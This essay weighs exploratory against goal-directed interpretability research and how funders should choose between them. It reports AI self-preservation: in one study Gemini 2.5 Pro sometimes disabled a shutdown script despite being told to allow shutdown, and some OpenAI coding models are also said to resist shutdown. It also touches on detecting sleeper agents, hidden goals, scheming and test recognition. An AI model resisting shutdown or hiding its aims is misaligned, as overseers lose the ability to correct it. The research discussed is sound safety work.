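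None of this measures use in AI safety. Mosbach and colleagues counted any work that deepens understanding of language systems, including studies of a model's behaviour alone. They left out effects on policy and users' trust, as well as the machine-learning conferences and company websites where many of the 24 findings first appeared. Only one of their respondents was a practitioner from industry who wasn't a researcher, and 41 per cent were doctoral students.

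Mosbach and colleagues cite the indirect-object circuit as influential work that went beyond toy models, yet it is at level 0 in the audit. Induction heads are also at level 0, although Orgad, Barez and colleagues report in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the standard architecture for language models. Older models of Mamba's type had no equivalent of the induction heads' copying mechanism, and Mamba's designers added a way for the model to select what it keeps in memory. This was a substantial practical result from exploratory research, but it improved models' capabilities rather than their safety.

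Orgad and colleagues take the 2024 study as evidence that the field's influence is mainly conceptual, a less favourable reading than the study's own. Their reading is fair for citations as a whole, most of which only give background, but it understates the new methods among the strongly influenced papers. They also report that 21.8 per cent of submissions to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable had at least one reviewer object that the work wasn't actionable enough. The share is probably higher in the field at large, since these researchers chose to submit to a workshop on that subject.

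Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining AI, drawn from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. When people checked 25 of the answers, they agreed with the model 88 per cent of the time. About 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent included a study with users. Yet of the 34 people surveyed, 44 per cent said that explanation methods had helped significantly and another 32 per cent said moderately. Satisfied users may have been more willing to respond. Most respondents had used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input affected the output, so their experience is weak evidence about probes, steering or SAEs.

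## What the record says for and against each way of funding

Findings from exploratory and goal-directed research were used in safety work at nearly the same rate, so the audit's counts give funders little reason to prefer either kind. People in the field still have strong preferences, mostly based on things the counts don't measure, such as how much a rare breakthrough is worth and whether it would come in time.

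### The case for open-ended research

The first commenter on Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing projects by their expected impact. The commenter wrote that "for the most important breakthroughs, it's nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" (an account of how the work will eventually do good) in advance. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. The commenter also thought that considering only plans likely to work within ten years would create a feeling of scarcity that discourages people from making such discoveries.

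Newton's example is weak evidence because we remember the curious people whose work mattered. Tracing weapons back to their origins had the same problem. Newton was just as curious about alchemy, which he studied for many years without a comparable result.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues, without relying on famous examples, that researchers should try to understand networks completely. Gao compares this to using a debugger, a tool that shows a program's internal state while it runs. Without one, programmers have to make the program print messages at various points, and each message gives only a small and possibly misleading clue. Gao expects a similar advantage from understanding a model's mechanisms, especially when two explanations predict the same behaviour, since a scheming model and an honest one, for example, may act alike in every test.

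Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from today's. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working.

Gao wants progress to be measurable. One test replaces a model's activations with simulated ones based on researchers' explanations, and checks whether the model still performs well. On the strictest tests available, every existing method scores zero, so researchers use easier tests and gradually make them harder. This creates an incentive problem, because a paper that meets a stricter standard may describe a circuit that looks no more impressive than an older one. Gao wants the field to value rigour more. Funders could help by paying for stricter tests of results that already look convincing.

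One reader replied to Gao that a capable model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind, and that being certain of the answer to even one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The reader saw little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one if Gao would accept approximate answers. Another reader defended Gao's goal by arguing that partial tools are limited, because using a tool's signal to correct a model favors problems the tool can't detect. A deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause instead.

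The audit supports funding curiosity-driven work more than funding the pursuit of complete understanding. The four exploratory findings in use are probes, superposition, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and attribution graphs, and each gives only a partial view of a model. None of the four circuits has been used for safety, although they come closest to the complete understanding Gao wants. Among ten exploratory findings, chance would produce a split this uneven about 8 per cent of the time. The split is only a hint, because the comparison was chosen after the results were known. Gao could also reply that complete understanding becomes useful only once somebody achieves it for a model that matters.

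### The case for starting from a problem

Google DeepMind's team used to share Gao's goal, and its essay gives several reasons for giving it up. SAEs copied activations with errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Backup parts like those in the indirect-object circuit made it hard to tell what any one part of a network did. Current models also pick words partly at random, use tools and hold long conversations, so an explanation of one step covers little of their behaviour. The team accepts that more time and money might overcome these problems.

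The team favours short feedback loops because it believes that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers move faster when they can test each one. "Basic science without clear milestones feels like fumbling in the dark," the team writes in its essay. It would favour short feedback loops even if AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, were 20 years away.

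Its study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the approach at its best. The model had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer, and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would get it shut down. Sometimes it prevented this by disabling a script, even when instructed, "please let us shut you down", and this looked like self-preservation.

The team began with the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time. They ended the investigation without using a probe or an SAE.

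Researchers who had started with a favourite technique might have spent months on the same question. But this was an easy case, because the model's written output showed what had confused it. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

A stated problem can also mislead researchers if their proxy task represents it poorly. The essay gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". This detector could get a perfect score on a test of such confessions and still miss a model that lies strategically. The team therefore recommends continuing to look for ways the task could differ from the real goal.

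*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits several people, including Stephen Casper, with making these points earlier. Casper's 2023 *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* argued that the field should judge its tools by whether they help engineers solve real problems.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, writing that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves and blaming a flawed assumption at the root of the field. Hendrycks was not neutral, since he had helped develop two goal-directed alternatives, representation engineering and the unlearning method RMU. Still, their criticism was reasonable in May 2025, when no exploratory finding on the audit's list had reached level 2. Later that year, Anthropic used SAEs in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three months after their article, Potts (2025)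 wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories was rising fast.

A long critique posted on LessWrong in 2023 reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce the risks from AI and rejected most of them. Its central claim was that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. A little over a year later, its author graded the critique claim by claim.

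The author still thought the central claim was basically right, but was no longer confident it would stay right. The author knew of no interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. The claim that auditing models for deception was out of reach now looked a little too strong, and the warning that useful results would be too dangerous to publish looked mostly wrong. The author had not expected SAEs to work so well, or simple probes to detect sleeper agents.

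There have since been exceptions to the central claim, including the steering of a suspicious Sonnet 4.5 and work in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for a hidden goal without the training data. But the claim is still a good first guess, because prompting has done well compared with steering, and investigators of the 2026 break-ins learned a lot by simply rerunning the models.

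### Exploring first and testing afterwards

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic combines the two approaches. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries whatever seems promising until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the work, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

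Google DeepMind's team also allows exploration, with a time limit. It advises researchers to decide in advance how long to explore, and it aims for two weeks. Every few days, they should stop to ask what they have learned. At the end, they should look for a task that tests their idea, even one they think of only then. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, again with a fixed limit, and should then usually move on. The team would allow longer for slow work, such as designing new kinds of network.

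Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin followed this pattern in a project the team supervised. They wanted to know what a language model learns from being trained to reason at length, so they compared, token by token, how a reasoning model and the model it came from would continue the same text. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its work. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the original model could also check its work fairly well. It seemed to have the skill already but not to use it at the right times.

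They devised a test only after that. They had the original model write the answers, used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, and triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody could have set that task at the start, because it depended on what they had found.

The time limit of two weeks, plus one two-week extension, would probably have been too strict for the assistant axis, which took a month or two to find. A sensible supervisor might have let the work continue, since the team's advice allows for signs of progress. The essay accepts that Lindsey's team can justify being less strict because it has early access to new models and good judgement about what to pursue. A funder can check a group's access to such models much more easily than its judgement.

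Google DeepMind researchers also tried exploring without a goal. They read through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training and found some odd moments, including one in which the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading". But they report that the work was much less productive until they had a tentative purpose, such as finding out whether this training makes models suspect they are being tested.

The team's other safeguard is to explore where useful discoveries seem likely, such as in models that reason at length or in real cases of bad behaviour. The team holds research on toy networks and very small language models to a higher standard, because their quirks may not carry over to large models. In the past, this rule would have done harm by discouraging the early work on superposition and SAEs, two of the four exploratory findings in use. It makes more sense now that researchers can study models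 that deceive people and recognise when they are being tested, which no model did convincingly in 2022.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term programme to fully explain models. The team now concentrates on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, so by mid-2028 at the latest.

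Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new needs than with disappointment, although the team has found it hard to explain a model completely. Developers need monitors that don't depend on a model's written reasoning, and ways to investigate incidents such as the 2026 break-ins and explain them to the public. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

Anthropic has dropped completeness as its main goal but is keeping some basic science. Its team will continue to study how models think and how they generalise, or apply what they learned in training to new situations. In some of this work, the team looks for explanations at a higher level than individual features and circuits.

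The field's two best-known industrial teams have moved in the same direction within about a year. Both know the methods well and had reasons to defend their earlier work, so their judgement should count for a good deal, but it doesn't establish that the earlier research was a mistake. Anthropic's investigators used SAEs and attribution graphs that came out of the long-term programme, and a team can reasonably switch to using its tools once it has some. Some researchers have also become more hopeful about complete understanding, including Cammarata, who thinks most neurons are readable.

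### Do rare successes matter most?

The strongest reason to discount the audit's counts is that they give every finding in use equal weight. If one discovery in a hundred is worth more than the other 99 together, the share of findings that reach a product is a poor guide to which research to fund. A random sample of ten exploratory findings would miss a one-in-a-hundred success about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The audit's list consists of famous findings, so it is less likely to miss such a success, but it can't be used to estimate how often one occurs.

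When asked whether basic science produces the most important insights, Google DeepMind's team replies, "We think this might be true!" Its members disagree about how much weight to give this, but they want part of the field to keep doing basic science. They worry that a researcher can spend many months on an idea without knowing whether it is one of the important ones.

A small funder may also worry that it will never see a success. If each project has a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough, a funder of five projects has about a 5 per cent chance of supporting at least one, and a funder of 200 has about an 87 per cent chance. However, the expected benefit per project is the same for both. The lower chance of a success is a reason for a small funder to avoid such projects only if it needs successes of its own to show its donors.

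### How a deadline can reverse the choice

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that researchers could succeed at interpretability before AI reaches "an overwhelming level of power". According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, he hoped in April 2025 for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Google DeepMind's team wrote in December 2025 that work that pays off within two to five years, or by the end of 2030, was especially valuable because AGI was likely enough to arrive in that period. If both estimates are right, the scan would precede AGI only if it arrived near the start of its estimated range and AGI arrived near the end of its own.

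In a hypothetical case, a funder can pay one team for six years. The team could carry out six one-year projects on stated problems, each with a 50 per cent chance of producing a benefit of 2. The expected benefit is 1 per project, or 6 in total. Or the team could explore for all six years, with a 10 per cent chance of a discovery worth 100. Exploring is the better choice here because its expected benefit is 10.

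Now suppose that after three years AI becomes so powerful that new safety research comes too late. Short projects would then become the better choice, because the team would have finished three of them, with an expected benefit of 3, while the exploration would have produced nothing.

Nobody knows the deadline, so let q be the probability that the team has all six years, and suppose that otherwise it has three. The expected benefits are

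- exploring: 10q
- stated problems: 6q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 3q.

They are equal when q = 3/7, or about 0.43. A funder should pay for exploration if they think the chance of six years is higher than that, and for the short projects if they think it is lower.

The other disagreements change this threshold. If a breakthrough were worth 200 instead of 100, exploring would be better whenever q was above 0.18. The threshold also falls to 0.18 if the short projects are worth half as much, which could happen if their tools stopped working on later models, as Gao expects of many pragmatic methods. Two funders who agree about the deadline could therefore still choose differently.

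The example probably undervalues exploration, because it assumes that six years of exploratory research produce nothing until the end. Three of the four exploratory findings in use came into use within three years of publication. The delay from the start of the research was longer, but the assistant axis took only a month or two to find. Funders who expect to have little time can still fund short explorations.

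### Can anyone name useful goals in advance?

In a companion essay, Google DeepMind's team names several goals for interpretability, including determining whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused, building monitors that take little compute, stopping models from recognising tests, and influencing what models learn during training. The team chose goals that suit the field's strengths. It considers interpretability good at producing unexpected insights but weak at giving complete or precise explanations, so it would rather look for evidence about one suspicious act than try to prove that a model is safe in general.

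The record suggests that people can often predict what will be needed, but not which discovery will meet the need. Researchers foresaw that models might behave well only when tested, and companies could easily have predicted that they would need cheap monitors. But the tools that met these needs came partly from a study of a maze-solving network and from Alain and Bengio's curiosity about the layers of neural networks.

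Nobody could have commissioned a tool to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, because nobody knew that it would. NLAs helped because their developers' goal, detecting what models leave out of their outputs, was broad enough to cover faults they hadn't imagined. A funder who wants researchers to state their goals could ask for similarly broad ones.

Even Google DeepMind's team sometimes recommends waiting to set a proxy task. It expects future models to reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would make their reasoning unreadable, and it considers this problem a high priority. But it can't tell which of today's experimental models resemble the ones companies will use, so a proxy task set now might measure the wrong thing.

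*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both essays from December 2025, takes a middle position. It agrees with the pragmatists that research needs to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but argues that both sides miss something important.

### What outside funders have paid for

Open Philanthropy, a large private funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, has invited proposals for both kinds of research. In 2021 it asked for work towards reverse-engineering networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated. This was Gao's goal with a safety purpose added. In 2025 the funder planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of AI safety research, including monitors that read activations and practical uses of interpretability, but also toy models and better ways of finding features. The 2025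 call was therefore closer to a mixture of the two kinds, although the eventual grants may have had a different balance.

Staffing estimates roughly show where the field's effort goes. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on figuring out models' internal algorithms. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* estimates 30 to 60 for a mixed group that includes pragmatic research. These figures don't show how effort divides between exploratory and goal-directed work, because the second group also includes some very theoretical projects and the survey counts other kinds of interpretability separately. The figures also include people at AI companies, so outside funders pay for only some of the people counted.

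If each person cost $200,000 a year, the reverse engineering alone would cost $20 million to $40 million annually. That is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, which says that tens of millions of dollars went into the field but gives no breakdown.

These numbers matter because Google DeepMind's advice is about what the next researcher should work on, not how to divide the whole field. The team thinks curiosity-driven work attracts more people than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most. It therefore wants more people to do pragmatic work, though it admits that it is hard to tell whether reverse engineering is overcrowded. Someone could agree with this advice and still want half the field to do exploratory work.

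The advice also came a year before Anthropic announced its change. Two large industrial teams are now concentrating on nearer problems, so an additional grant for long-term research may do more good than it would have in 2025. AI companies have reason to pay for monitors and audits because they need them to release their products. They have less reason to pay for stricter tests of old results or for a slow study of how small networks learn, and outside researchers can do both without access to a frontier model.
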